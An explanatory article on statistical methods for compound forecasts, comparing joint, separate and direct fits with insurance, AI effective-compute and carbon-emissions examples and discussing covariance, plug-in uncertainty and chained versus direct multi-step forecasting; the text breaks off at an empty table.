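# Joint versus separate fitting of components in compound forecasting models

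## What does it mean to fit a compound forecast jointly or separately?

A compound forecast is a forecast of a quantity calculated from two or more estimated parts. For example, an insurer's yearly cost is the number of claims multiplied by the average amount per claim, so an insurer that expects 100 claims of $2,000 each expects to pay $200,000. The number of claims and the average amount per claim are the components of this forecast. The quantity the insurer wants to know, the yearly cost, is its target.

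The insurer could also forecast its total claim cost directly from what it paid in past years, without considering how many claims made up each figure. *Applying Generalized Linear Models to Insurance Data* (Tevet, Frees and colleagues, 2016) describes the choice between two models, one for the frequency of claims and one for their average severity, and a single model of the "pure premium", which is the expected claim cost per year of cover. Actuaries traditionally used two models, though the single model has gained popularity. *Predicting Components of a Target Value Versus Predicting the Target Value Directly* (Sooklal and Hosein, 2024) calls these approaches component and composite predictors, respectively, and compares them using ten machine-learning algorithms.

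Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence often combine two quantities, training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a method needs to reach a given performance, relative to an earlier method, and it rises as methods improve. Effective compute is the product of the two. If a new method reaches the same performance as an old one with a third of the operations, a training run that uses it has three times the effective compute of an equally large run with the old method.

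Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early calculation of this kind in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold, while the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, fell 25-fold. They multiplied the two and got 7.5 million, in a part of the paper they flagged as more speculative than the rest. For recent years, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about 5 times a year and growth in algorithmic efficiency at roughly 2 to 6 times a year. Together, those rates would make effective compute grow 10 to 30 times a year.

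Unlike the insurer's cost, which is recorded in its accounts, effective compute cannot be measured directly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that it is a relative measure, and it has a value only once someone has chosen a reference model and a measure of performance. A forecaster who wants to project AI progress without its components therefore needs a different target that is recorded, such as test scores. In *Trends in AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, the best score on Epoch's capabilities index rises by 14 points a year from September 2024, and a forecaster can extend that line without any figure for compute or algorithms.

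### Turning products into sums

Products are awkward to fit, and forecasters usually get rid of them by taking logarithms. The base-ten logarithm of a number is the power of ten that gives the number, so log 100 is 2 and log 1,000 is 3. Multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms:

log(yearly cost) = log(number of claims) + log(average claim)

log(effective compute) = log(physical compute) + log(algorithmic efficiency)

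One unit on this scale is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. Epoch AI reports that training compute for frontier language models grows by a factor of 5 each year, which it also expresses as a doubling every 5.2 months or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Hernandez and Brown's two factors are about 5.5 and 1.4 orders of magnitude, which add up to 6.9.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind base a projection on three components: annual growth of 1.5 times in compute per dollar, 2.5 times in hardware spending and 3 times in algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. In base-10 logarithms, the sum is 0.18 + 0.40 + 0.48, or a little over one order of magnitude a year.

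Taking logarithms turns growth by a constant factor into a straight line, which is easy to fit. It also changes which errors count as large. If the cost turns out to be $200,000, a forecast of $400,000 misses by twice as many dollars as a forecast of $100,000, but on the logarithmic scale the two errors are equal because both forecasts are wrong by a factor of two. But averaging logarithms and converting back to dollars gives the geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average whenever the figures vary, so an insurer that needs its expected cost in dollars has to correct for the difference.

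### One insurer, three fits

Suppose a small insurer has three years of records. Its register gives the number of claims, a sample of claim files gives the average amount per claim, and the accounts give the total paid.

| Year | Claims in the register | Average claim in the sampled files | Total paid in the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | $2,500 | $250,000 |
| 2 | 100 | $2,000 | $260,000 |
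| 3 | 125 | $1,600 | $290,000 |

Multiplying the number of claims in the register by the average claim size in the sample gives $200,000 in every year, well below the total in the accounts. Perhaps the sample missed some of the largest claims, or the register missed some late ones.

The insurer uses one of the simplest possible models, in which each quantity has a steady level and individual years scatter around it. These levels are the model's parameters, and fitting means choosing their values to minimize some measure of error. Here the measure is the sum of the squared differences between the logarithms of the modeled and observed values.

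A direct fit estimates a model of the target from its own record, without modelling the components. The insurer uses only the last column, not the register or the files, and finds the single cost level closest to the column's three entries, which is about $266,000.

In a separate fit, the insurer estimates each component on its own data and then combines the results. It estimates the number of claims by keeping the errors on the register small, which gives 100. In a second calculation, it estimates the average claim size by keeping the errors on the sampled files small, which gives $2,000. Multiplying the two gives a forecast of $200,000. Neither calculation uses the accounts, so the insurer could finish without noticing that it had paid more than $200,000 in every year on record.

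A joint fit keeps the components in the model but estimates all their parameters together, with the target's record among the data. Write n for the level of claims and a for the level of the average claim, and N, A and C for the three entries in a given year. The insurer then chooses n and a to minimise, summed over the three years,

(log N − log n)² + (log A − log a)² + (log C − log n − log a)²

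The last term ties the components to the accounts. The best compromise is about 110 claims of $2,200 each, or $242,000 in total. Each of the three fitted quantities differs from its own record by a factor of about 1.1, because the joint fit gives every entry the same weight and so spreads the disagreement evenly. An insurer that trusts its accounts more than its sample would give the last column more weight and get a total closer to $266,000.

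Real insurers fit more elaborate models. scikit-learn's *Tweedie regression on insurance claims*, a worked example from the documentation of a machine-learning library, uses data on 678,013 French motor policies. The separate fit has two models. One predicts the number of claims and is estimated on every policy in the training data by minimising the Poisson deviance, a measure of misfit suited to counts. The other predicts the average claim amount and is estimated only on policies that had a claim. The direct fit models the total claim amount per policy. Because most of those totals are zero and a few are large, it needs the Tweedie distribution, which combines a spike at zero with a continuous spread of positive amounts.

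A joint fit may add nothing with ordinary claims data of this kind. Delong, Lindholm and Wüthrich (2021), in *Making Tweedie's compound Poisson model more accessible*, give the likelihood of the standard insurance model, which is the probability the model assigns to the recorded data. The logarithm of this likelihood splits into one part for claim counts and another for claim sizes, and no parameter appears in both. Maximizing the whole is therefore the same as maximizing each part separately, and the total adds no information because it is just the sum of the recorded claims. The invented insurer's case is different because its accounts contain information that the register and the files lack. A joint fit can also change the answer when the components share a parameter.

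### The vocabulary of error

Three years is a small sample, and a different three would have given different levels. The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of the error that comes from having limited data. The insurer's counts scatter around 100 by about 22 per cent, so the standard error of a level estimated from three years is 22 per cent divided by the square root of three, or about 13 per cent. With thirty years of records and the same scatter, it would be about 4 per cent.

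Those thirty years of data would not make the thirty-first year less variable. Even if an insurer knew the level of claims perfectly, next year's count would typically differ from it by about 22 per cent. Uncertainty about a parameter shrinks as data accumulate, but uncertainty about a future outcome also includes year-to-year variation, which does not shrink. Published ranges often cover only uncertainty about the parameter. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimate that better algorithms doubled effective compute about every nine months, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months. They calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which means repeating the estimate on random resamples of the data. The interval describes how precisely their data determine the average pace, so the pace in a particular future year could fall outside it without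 contradicting their estimate.

Covariance measures how much two quantities move together, and correlation is covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1. In the invented table, the busy year had the small claims, so the covariance is negative. The first two columns multiply to exactly $200,000 in each year, but their averages, about 102 claims and $2,033, multiply to about $206,700. The covariance is the first figure minus the second, or about −$6,700. Actual portfolios can show a milder version of this pattern. *Regression for Copula-linked Compound Distributions with Applications in Modeling Aggregate Insurance Claims* (2019) reports that, in insurance data on government entities, policyholders with more claims tend to have smaller ones.

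Estimation errors can also be correlated. In the joint fit, the accounts pull the product of the estimated claim count and average claim towards $266,000, so when the estimated count is too high, the estimated average tends to be too low.

Identification concerns whether data can, in principle, distinguish between different values of a model's parameters. The accounts alone cannot identify the insurer's two levels, since 110 claims of $2,200 and 220 claims of $1,100 give the same total, and a longer run of totals leaves the same ambiguity. An extra assumption can sometimes resolve it. Smyth and Jørgensen (2001), in *Fitting Tweedie's Compound Poisson Model to Insurance Claims Data*, assume particular distributions for the number and size of claims. Under those assumptions, the scatter of the totals helps determine the split, because many small claims give steadier totals than a few large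 ones with the same expected cost. The accuracy of the split then depends on how well the assumed distributions match the actual claims.

Misspecification is a mismatch between the form of a model and the process that produced the data. The insurer's steady level is misspecified if costs are rising, as the last column suggests, and more years of data will not fix it. The definition of effective compute makes a similar assumption, because multiplying by a single efficiency figure implies that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, uses the concept but warns that one innovation might save a factor of two in a very small model and a factor of ten in a very large one. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho writes that he and his colleagues implicitly assumed in an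 earlier paper that all AI companies have equally good software at any given date, which he now calls clearly false. One critic argued that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than that paper's estimate.

One way to catch such trouble is a backtest, in which the forecaster fits the method to earlier data only and scores it on later data. When the insurer's model is fitted directly to the first two years of the accounts, it forecasts about $255,000 for the third, 12 per cent less than the $290,000 the insurer paid. Many published comparisons use a weaker check. The scikit-learn example sets aside 169,504 policies for testing, but it picks them at random from the same data, so the test measures how well a model carries over to other policies, not to later years. Only 6,237 of those policies had a claim with a payment, so even that score is rather noisy.

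### Two different questions

The three fits give central forecasts, or single best estimates, of $266,000, $200,000 and $242,000 for next year's cost. One way to compare the procedures is by how close their central forecasts tend to be to the actual cost. An insurer deciding how much money to hold in reserve also needs a range that shows how high the cost could be in a bad year. The range has to be calibrated, meaning that if the insurer issues many 80 per cent ranges, about 80 per cent of the outcomes should fall inside them.

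A forecaster might estimate both components well and multiply them, but treat each first-step estimate as if it were known exactly (statisticians call this a plug-in estimate). The central number may then be excellent while the range is far too narrow. How to combine the components' uncertainties depends on their covariance, which a separate fit does not estimate.

Genewein and colleagues offer tenfold yearly growth in effective compute for AI as a conservative figure. They note that the uncertainty in each factor compounds, so the true rate could be significantly larger or smaller, but they don't give a range. Ho gives one for software progress alone, which he defines to include gains from better data as well as better algorithms. His best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50 times (1.0 ± 0.7 orders of magnitude a year). A five-year projection using only his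 best guess would give a factor of 100,000, while the two ends of his interval, each held for five years, would give 32 and about 300 million.

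## What uncertainty is lost when components are estimated separately?

Fitting components separately does not estimate the covariance between them, so whoever combines them has to supply a value, and it is easy to assume zero without noticing. Whether zero is a good choice depends on where the errors come from.

### The covariance term

Take a forecast of effective compute built from two growth rates, both in orders of magnitude a year. Write c for the error in compute growth and e for the error in efficiency growth. On the logarithmic scale the components add, so the error in the total is c + e, and its square is

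(c + e)² = c² + e² + 2ce

If the errors average zero, the average of a squared error is its variance, and the average of ce is the covariance. The standard deviation, written σ, is the square root of the variance and measures the typical size of an error. Since covariance equals the correlation ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations,

σ²(total) = σ²(compute) + σ²(efficiency) + 2ρ σ(compute) σ(efficiency)

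Suppose, using invented figures, that compute grows 0.6 orders of magnitude a year with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that efficiency grows 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The total grows 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, or about 12.6-fold. Its variance is the sum of the two variances, 0.01 and 0.04, and the covariance term, 0.04ρ, where ρ is the correlation. If the correlation is zero, the total has a variance of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.224. If the correlation is −0.8, the covariance term subtracts 0.032, leaving a variance of 0.018 and a standard deviation of 0.134.

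Over five years the central forecast is growth of 5.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 316,000. If the standard deviations describe uncertainty about two steady growth rates, an error in a rate repeats every year, so the standard deviation after five years is five times the yearly one. The ranges below assume normally distributed errors, for which an 80 per cent range extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the centre.

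| Correlation | Standard deviation, one year | Standard deviation, five years | 80 per cent range for five-year growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.134 | 0.67 | 44,000 to 2.3 million |
| 0 | 0.224 | 1.12 | 12,000 to 8.6 million |
| +0.5 | 0.265 | 1.32 | 6,400 to 15.7 million |
| +1 | 0.300 | 1.50 | 3,800 to 26.4 million |

The forecast for each component is the same in the first and last rows, but the upper end differs by a factor of more than ten.

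If 0.1 and 0.2 instead describe year-to-year variation, and each year's variation is independent of the last, good and bad years partly cancel. The standard deviation then grows with the square root of the number of years. After five years it is 0.30, 0.50, 0.59 or 0.67 for the four correlations in the table.

The formula also shows where better data would help. At zero correlation, efficiency contributes 0.04 of the total variance of 0.05. Halving the standard deviation for compute would lower the total standard deviation only from 0.224 to 0.206, while halving the one for efficiency would lower it to 0.141. The number of covariances to specify grows quickly with the number of components, from three for three components to ten for five.

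### Estimation errors and future outcomes

Two correlations can go into the formula, one between the errors in the estimates and one between the outcomes themselves, such as next year's growth in compute and in efficiency. The two correlations often have opposite signs.

Estimation errors tend to offset each other when a forecaster fits both components to the same outcome, as in the insurer's joint fit. Suppose the errors in the insurer's register, claim files and accounts were independent and had equal variance on the logarithmic scale. The errors in the estimated number of claims and average claim would then have a correlation of −0.5. If the accounts had a quarter of the error variance of either other record, the correlation would be −0.8.

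An insurer that ignored these correlations would report too wide a range for its total cost. At a correlation of −0.5, it would overstate the standard deviation by 41 per cent, and at −0.8 it would report more than twice the correct value.

If the insurer instead fits the register and the files separately, and their errors are independent, it is correct to assume a correlation of zero. The range for the total is wider than in the joint fit, as it should be, because the insurer has not used the accounts. Separate fits can still produce offsetting errors if one component is a ratio. For example, a forecaster who calculates algorithmic efficiency by dividing effective compute by physical compute will underestimate efficiency whenever the figure for physical compute is too high. Inputs that rise together can also produce offsetting errors, because it is then hard to separate their effects.

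Future outcomes often move in the same direction because they share a cause. An investment boom can pay for more chips and for more researchers, who find better algorithms. Suppose a typical boom adds 0.07 orders of magnitude to a year's compute growth and 0.14 to its efficiency growth, and a typical slump subtracts the same amounts. If the rest of the variation in each component is independent, the covariance is 0.07 × 0.14, or about 0.01. With the standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2 from above, the correlation is about 0.5.

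Ignoring the two correlations therefore causes errors in opposite directions. A forecaster who assumes zero correlation reports a range two-thirds too wide if the true correlation is −0.8, and about 15 per cent too narrow if it is +0.5. Using one correlation in place of the other is worse. Statistical software commonly reports the correlation between estimates, and a forecaster who applied a reported −0.8 to outcomes with a correlation of +0.5 would give a range about half as wide as it should be.

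A full forecast needs both. If h is the number of years ahead and yearly variation is independent from one year to the next, then

variance of the total after h years = h² × (variance from estimation) + h × (variance from yearly variation)

Each bracket has its own covariance term. Suppose that in both brackets the two components have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, with a correlation of −0.8 between estimation errors and +0.5 between yearly outcomes. For one year ahead, the correct standard deviation is 0.30, and ignoring both correlations gives 0.32, because the two omissions nearly cancel. For five years ahead, the correct figure is 0.89, and ignoring both correlations gives 1.22. The estimation part grows with the square of the horizon, so its covariance eventually matters more than that of the outcomes. A boom that lasts several years would make the outcome part larger again, because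 yearly outcomes would no longer be independent and their combined variance would grow faster than the formula assumes.

### When a first estimate counts as exact

A forecaster who uses plug-in estimates discards their uncertainty before combining the components. Economists call one model's output a generated regressor when it serves as an input to another model.

Suppose the forecaster in the invented example enters efficiency growth as exactly 0.5. Only the uncertainty about compute remains, and the 80 per cent range for five-year growth narrows to between 72,000 and 1.4 million. If the errors are independent, that range will contain the outcome only about 43 per cent of the time. The range of 10 to 30 times a year for effective compute, calculated earlier from figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, has the same defect because it combines a range for algorithmic efficiency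 with a single figure for compute.

Murphy and Topel (1985), in *Estimation and Inference in Two-Step Econometric Models*, showed that significance tests based on uncorrected second-step errors are biased even in large samples. More data do not cure the problem if both steps get more of it, since both errors shrink at the same rate and the missing part remains the same share of the whole. Their correction works without refitting the two models jointly. For a single parameter in each step, it has the form

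corrected variance = V₂ + s²V₁ + 2sK

V₂ is the variance the second estimate would have if the first were exact, which is what ordinary software reports. V₁ is the variance of the first estimate. The sensitivity s measures how far the second estimate moves when the first moves by one unit. K is the covariance between the error in the first estimate and the error the second would have even if the first were exact. The correction applies the covariance rule again, to the sum of the second estimate's own error and the error carried over from the first. When the two steps use independent data, K is zero and the correction can only widen the range.

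Hardin (2002), in *The robust variance estimator for two-stage models*, gives the matrix version for models with several parameters. The sensitivities and covariances come from the derivatives of the two models' log-likelihoods, so an analyst can calculate them after fitting both models. Hardin applies it to data on 100 credit-card applicants from an econometrics textbook. The first model estimates each applicant's probability of acceptance from age, income, home ownership and self-employment. The second uses that probability, along with age, income and monthly spending, to predict the number of derogatory reports on the applicant's credit record.

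Before the correction, the coefficient on spending was 3.4 times its standard error, above the conventional significance threshold of about 2. The correction roughly doubled the standard error and cut the ratio to 1.6. The finding about spending therefore became doubtful, even though spending was not an input to the first model. The standard error for the acceptance probability nearly tripled, from 3.7 to 10.8.

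A hundred applicants are too few to determine how large the correction should be. Hardin's alternative, a "sandwich" estimator that relies less on the assumed distributions, raised the standard error for spending by about half, so the coefficient is 2.3 times its standard error. In his simulations, both methods gave intervals with close to the intended coverage when the models were correct. When the size of the errors in the second model varied with one of its inputs, the Murphy–Topel version underestimated the variance of that input's coefficient.

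To get the right range for a compound forecast, an analyst needs the covariance between the component estimates as well as their corrected standard errors. Suppose an analyst estimates compute growth with a standard error of 0.1, then calculates efficiency growth by subtracting that estimate from an estimate of effective-compute growth, which has an independent error with a standard error of 0.15. The sensitivity of the efficiency estimate to the compute estimate is −1, because any overestimate of compute growth lowers the efficiency estimate by the same amount. The corrected standard error for efficiency, which includes the error in compute, is 0.18. When the analyst adds the two components back together, the error in compute cancels and the total has a standard error of 0.15. Combining 0.1 and 0.18 as if the errors were independent would give 0.21.

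The problem extends beyond economics. Lipman and Rodriguez (2024), in *On Data Analysis Pipelines and Modular Bayesian Modeling*, describe political scientists who estimate legislators' preferences from voting records and then put the estimates into regressions as known values. They warn that this understates uncertainty and can also bias the final estimate, in which case widening the range around that estimate does not correct it. Jedhoff, Kutabi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation in Bayesian Two-Step Procedures*, write that using a single representative value from the first step, such as an average, "almost surely" leads to overconfidence. They instead use many draws from the first step to carry its uncertainty forward.

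### Combining low ends, likeliest values and averages

A common shortcut is to multiply the low ends of the components' ranges to get the product's low end, and the high ends to get its high end. In the invented example, the 80 per cent range is 2.96 to 5.35 times a year for compute and 1.75 to 5.71 times for efficiency. Multiplying the ends gives 5.2 to 30.5 for the total. If the errors are independent, the correct 80 per cent range is 6.5 to 24.4, and the shortcut's wider range would contain the outcome about 91 per cent of the time.

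Multiplying the ends of the components' ranges amounts to assuming a correlation of +1, so that a bad outcome for compute always goes with an equally bad outcome for efficiency. The resulting exaggeration grows with the number of components. If the components are independent and have equal spread on the logarithmic scale, the combined range on that scale is too wide by a factor equal to the square root of their number, which is about 1.7 for three components.

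Forecasters who add the most likely durations of successive steps make a different mistake. For example, a milestone might require three successive steps, each of which most likely takes about a year, has an even chance of taking less than two years, and takes 2.8 years on average. These durations follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed. The distribution is skewed because a step can save at most the time it was expected to take, while a delay can be much longer. Adding the most likely durations gives three years, but the average total is 8.5 years. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing within three years is only about 4 per cent.

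Averages add whatever the correlation between steps, so the total of 8.5 years would hold even if a delay in one step made delays in the others more likely. In a product, medians multiply if the components are jointly lognormal, but means multiply only if the components are uncorrelated.

To see why, let the natural logarithm of a component have mean μ and variance σ². A lognormal component has the median exp(μ) and the mean exp(μ + σ²/2). When two such components multiply, their logarithms add. If k is the covariance of the logarithms, the product has

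median = exp(μ₁ + μ₂)

mean = exp(μ₁ + μ₂ + σ₁²/2 + σ₂²/2 + k)

The median is the product of the two medians and does not depend on k. The mean is exp(k) times the product of the two means.

For five-year growth in the invented example, with uncertain but steady rates, the medians are 1,000 for compute and 316 for efficiency. Their product, 316,000, is the correct combined median at every correlation in the table. The means are about 1,940 and 4,480, and their product, 8.7 million, is the correct combined mean only at zero correlation. The combined mean is 33 million at a correlation of +0.5 and 1 million at −0.8. Over a single year, a correlation of +0.5 raises the mean by only about 5 per cent, so a forecaster who checks the method on short horizons may miss the problem.

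Forecasters therefore need to know the correlation to get the expected value right, but not to get the median right if the lognormal assumption holds. The expected value here also depends heavily on rare, enormous outcomes, whose probability is hard to estimate from a few years of data.

### Carbon emissions to 2100

Climate researchers have explicitly addressed the dependence between components in one compound forecast. It uses the Kaya identity, in which a country's carbon emissions equal its population times its gross domestic product (GDP) per person times its carbon intensity (the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of GDP). Raftery, Zimmer and colleagues (2017), in *Less than 2 °C warming by 2100 unlikely*, used this formula to forecast emissions and warming to 2100.

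The researchers used the United Nations' probabilistic projections for population. They fitted one model of the other two components, income per person and carbon intensity, to data on 152 countries from 1960 to 2010. The model treated income per person in the United States as a world frontier that grew at a constant average rate with random variation, and other countries could catch up with it at their own speeds. Carbon intensity followed a trend in each country, with deviations that faded over time, and the researchers used only the years after a country's intensity had peaked. The model was hierarchical: each country had its own parameters, but these came from a shared worldwide distribution, so estimates for countries with poor data also drew on data from the rest.

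The model allowed the yearly errors in a country's income and carbon intensity to be correlated, and the estimated correlation was about −0.16. When income was higher than predicted, intensity tended to be lower than predicted. Part of this may be arithmetic. Intensity is emissions divided by GDP, so overstating GDP raises measured income and lowers measured intensity by the same proportion. Population errors were not significantly correlated with errors in income or intensity, and the researchers treated population as independent.

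They then simulated many possible futures. For each one, they drew a complete set of parameters from the fitted model, drew random yearly errors with the estimated correlation, projected every country forward, and multiplied the components to get emissions. Because each run drew all its parameters together, the simulations preserved the correlations between estimation errors as well as those between yearly outcomes. The researchers took percentiles only from the simulated emissions, so they never had to multiply one component's low end by another's.

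The resulting 90 per cent range for cumulative emissions by 2100 was 2,300 to 5,700 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Combining the uncertainty in emissions with that in the climate's response gave a median warming of 3.2 °C and a 90 per cent range of 2.0 to 4.9 °C. Income accounted for 50 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of emissions in 2100, carbon intensity for 48 per cent and population for 2 per cent.

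If two components had equal spread and a correlation of −0.16, the standard deviation of their sum would be about 8 per cent smaller than if they were independent. This is only a rough guide to the effect here, because the −0.16 applies to yearly errors within one country, and much of the uncertainty about 2100 concerns long-run trends. World emissions are also a sum over countries, so if many countries exceed their forecasts at the same time, a model that leaves out the correlation between them will give too narrow a world range. Raftery and colleagues checked for this by comparing forecasts for five large regions with observed outcomes.

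They also ran backtests with data up to 1980, 1990 and 2000. World emissions up to 2010 stayed inside the 90 per cent range in all three, although they were well above the median after 2000, when China grew exceptionally fast. The longest test covered 30 years, while the projection runs for 90 years.

Liu and Raftery (2021), in *Country-based rate of emissions reductions should increase by 80% beyond nationally determined*, added data up to 2015 and a revised temperature model. Median forecast warming fell to 2.8 °C, with a 90 per cent range of 2.1 to 3.9 °C. Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2025), in *Mitigation efforts to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and meet the Paris Agreement*, used data up to 2024 and estimated median warming of 2.4 °C, with a range of 1.7 to 3.2 °C.

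Component errors also offset each other between 2015 and 2024. Carbon intensity fell by 25 per cent, against a median forecast of 20 per cent. World GDP grew by 41 per cent, against the roughly 32 per cent implied by the median forecasts for emissions and intensity. Both components ended 6 or 7 per cent away from these forecasts, but emissions rose by 5.6 per cent, close to the median forecast of 5.3 per cent. We would expect this pattern from a negative correlation, though a single nine-year episode is weak evidence for one.

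The new data narrowed the 90 per cent range for annual emissions in 2100 from 15–71 billion tonnes to 7–25 billion. This cut the width of the range by about two-thirds (the paper gives 75 per cent, which does not match its endpoints). The range for warming narrowed by only 36 per cent. It also includes uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to a given amount of carbon, which better emissions data do not reduce.

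Jiang and colleagues also reran the forecast on data up to 2015 with their updated methods and revised figures. They found median warming of 2.6 °C and an 18 per cent chance of staying below 2 °C. Liu and Raftery had found 2.8 °C and 5 per cent from data ending in the same year. Adding nine more years of observations changed the probability only from 18 to 17 per cent. The choice of method and source data therefore affected this probability far more than the new observations did, and simulations from a single fitted model do not include the uncertainty from that choice.

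## When should a direct fit forecast better, in theory?

A direct fit minimises the error in the target itself, whereas a separate fit chooses the parameters that best fit each component, and these may not forecast the target best. But a separate fit can draw on more data, and it uses more of the information in those data if its component models are correct.

Statisticians describe this trade-off by splitting the expected error of a forecast. Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, use the following split for forecasts several steps ahead:

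expected squared error = noise + squared bias + estimation variance

Noise is the unpredictable variation in outcomes, bias is the error from a misspecified model, and estimation variance is the square of the forecast's standard error. Doubling the length of the record roughly halves the estimation variance but does not change the bias. A direct fit usually has less bias and more estimation variance than a separate fit, so its forecasts tend to improve relative to those of a separate fit as the record grows.

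### Forecasting two steps ahead

A two-year forecast is a small compound forecast, because a forecaster can build it from two one-year steps or fit the two-year relationship directly. Suppose a yearly series has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each value has a correlation of 0.5 with the value one year earlier and 0.4 with the value two years earlier. The forecaster knows this year's value and wants to predict the one two years from now.

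A simple one-step model multiplies the latest value by a coefficient. With a variance of 1, the best coefficient equals the correlation, so the one-step model has a coefficient of 0.5. Applying it twice, which forecasters call chaining or recursive forecasting, gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The direct fit relates each value to the one two years earlier and gets 0.4. For any coefficient b, the variance of the two-year error is

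1 − 2 × 0.4 × b + b²

The expected squared error is 0.8625 with the chained coefficient of 0.25 and 0.84 with the direct coefficient of 0.4. The difference, 0.0225, is the square of the gap between the two coefficients.

Chaining does worse here because the one-step model is wrong. In that model, this year affects the year after next only through next year, so the two-year correlation would be 0.25. The forecaster could also improve the one-step model by using the last two values, which would have coefficients of 0.4 and 0.2. If the series follows that model, chaining it gives an error variance of 0.835, slightly lower than the direct fit's 0.84. A direct fit that used the same two values would match that variance, given enough data.

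Chaining can also reproduce the direct forecast if the forecaster chooses the one-step coefficient to do so. A coefficient of 0.632, applied twice, gives 0.4. Green and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models that use the last two values: for every direct two-step model, there is a one-step model that gives the same forecasts when chained. The bias in the example therefore comes from fitting the coefficient to one-year errors. A coefficient of 0.632 would raise the variance of those errors from 0.75 to about 0.77, so fitting to them alone does not produce it. A joint fit to one-year and two-year errors would give a coefficient between 0.5 and 0.632.

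Measurement error can produce this pattern. Suppose the underlying series has a correlation of 0.8 with its last value and 0.64 with the one before, as a one-step model would imply, but measurement error makes up 37.5 per cent of the recorded variance. The recorded correlations are then 62.5 per cent as large, at 0.5 and 0.4. The noise reduces the direct fit's coefficient once, while chaining applies the reduction twice. In simulations, Green and colleagues found that direct forecasts tended to do better when measurement error dominated, and chained forecasts when most of the variation came from real shocks to the series.

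### Small samples and long chains

If the simple one-step model is right, the two-year correlation really is 0.25. Both procedures then estimate the correct coefficient, but the chained estimate is more precise. In large samples of n years, its variance is about 0.75/n, compared with about 1.31/n for the direct estimate.

With 20 years of data, estimation adds about 0.04 to the chained forecast's error variance and 0.07 to the direct one's. Noise adds another 0.94, so the totals are 0.975 and 1.003. Always predicting the series' average would give an error variance of 1. The direct fit is therefore no better than using no model, though the large-sample formulas are only rough for a series this short.

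The one-step model uses every one-year movement, while the direct fit uses two-year movements, which contain an extra year of shocks. The two-year movements also overlap, so 20 of them contain less independent information than 20 separate observations would.

The same approximations show where the two procedures break even if the series depends on at most its last two values:

| Two-year correlation | Cost of bias in chaining | Extra estimation variance in direct fit | Direct fit wins beyond |
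|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.56/n | never |
| 0.30 | 0.0025 | 0.45/n | about 180 years |
| 0.40 | 0.0225 | 0.14/n | about 6 years |

In the middle row, chaining the one-step model forecasts better with 50 years of data, even though that model is wrong. In the last row, the direct fit forecasts better with almost any record long enough to be worth modelling.

Errors in the one-step model can accumulate more over a longer chain. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) applies this to the choice between daily and monthly data. Daily data give more observations and so a more precise estimate, but a one-year forecast then takes 365 steps instead of 12. If an estimated growth factor is 0.1 per cent too high at every step, the forecast is 44 per cent too high after 365 steps and 1.2 per cent too high after 12. This comparison overstates the disadvantage of daily data, because the error per step should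 be smaller with 30 times as many observations.

The paper describes the divergence as exponential, which is right for a series that keeps growing. In a series that returns to its average, the chained forecast approaches that average and its error eventually fades. Green and colleagues derive a factor by which chaining multiplies the one-step estimation variance. For a model with one coefficient φ and h steps, this factor is (hφ^(h−1))². If φ is 0.9, the factor is 3.2 after two steps and 14 after twelve. If φ is 0.5, it is 1 after two steps and almost zero after twelve.

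Nonlinear models add another source of bias. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, notes that chained nonlinear forecasts remain biased even in large samples. The chain passes on a single value for the intermediate year instead of the full range of possible values. If next year's value averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the following year's value is its square, the expected result is 10, but squaring the average gives 9. Simulating many intermediate values removes this error if the model is otherwise right.

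The review says that forecasters often prefer direct fits for nonlinear models for this reason. Green and colleagues point out that chaining can also reduce bias, because applying a nonlinear model twice produces a richer formula. In their example, chaining a model with three terms and three parameters produces five terms without adding parameters, while a direct model of the original form still has three terms. They tested this with very small neural networks on ETTm1, a standard dataset from an electricity transformer. Over 50 runs, the chained networks had lower average error two steps ahead but varied more from run to run. They deliberately limited the networks' capacity, which gives a richer formula more room to help, so larger networks might not show the same advantage.

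### Forecasting a total from its parts

Economists have studied the same choice for sums, such as whether to forecast national employment with one equation or one for each industry. Their results also apply to the logarithm of a product, which is the sum of the logarithms of its components.

If a forecaster knows the process that generates the parts, a forecast based on all the parts' histories cannot have a larger expected squared error than one based on the total's history alone. The parts can be added up to give the total, so their histories contain all the information in the total's history and possibly more. The same argument applies to products. Kohn (1982) and Luetkepohl (1984) worked out when the extra information does not improve the forecast. One such case is when every part follows the same dynamics and none affects the others, because the total then follows those dynamics too.

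This guarantee does not cover separate forecasts in which each part has only its own history as an input. Suppose an insurer's repair bills vary unpredictably around their average, with a variance of 1, and its legal costs are above or below their average by exactly as much as repair bills were the year before. Neither series can be predicted from its own history, so separate forecasts can only predict the two averages, and the total has an error variance of 2. But a high total one year tends to be followed by a high total the next. A direct forecast from the last total alone therefore reduces the error variance to 1.5, and using a long record of totals brings it close to 1.

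Separate fits forecast better instead if the two parts are independent and behave differently. Suppose one part has a correlation of 0.9 with its own last value and the other is pure noise, both with a variance of 1. A direct fit uses only the total, so it cannot fully separate the predictable part from the noise.

| Error variance for next year's total | Legal costs follow repair bills | Independent parts |
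|---|---|---|
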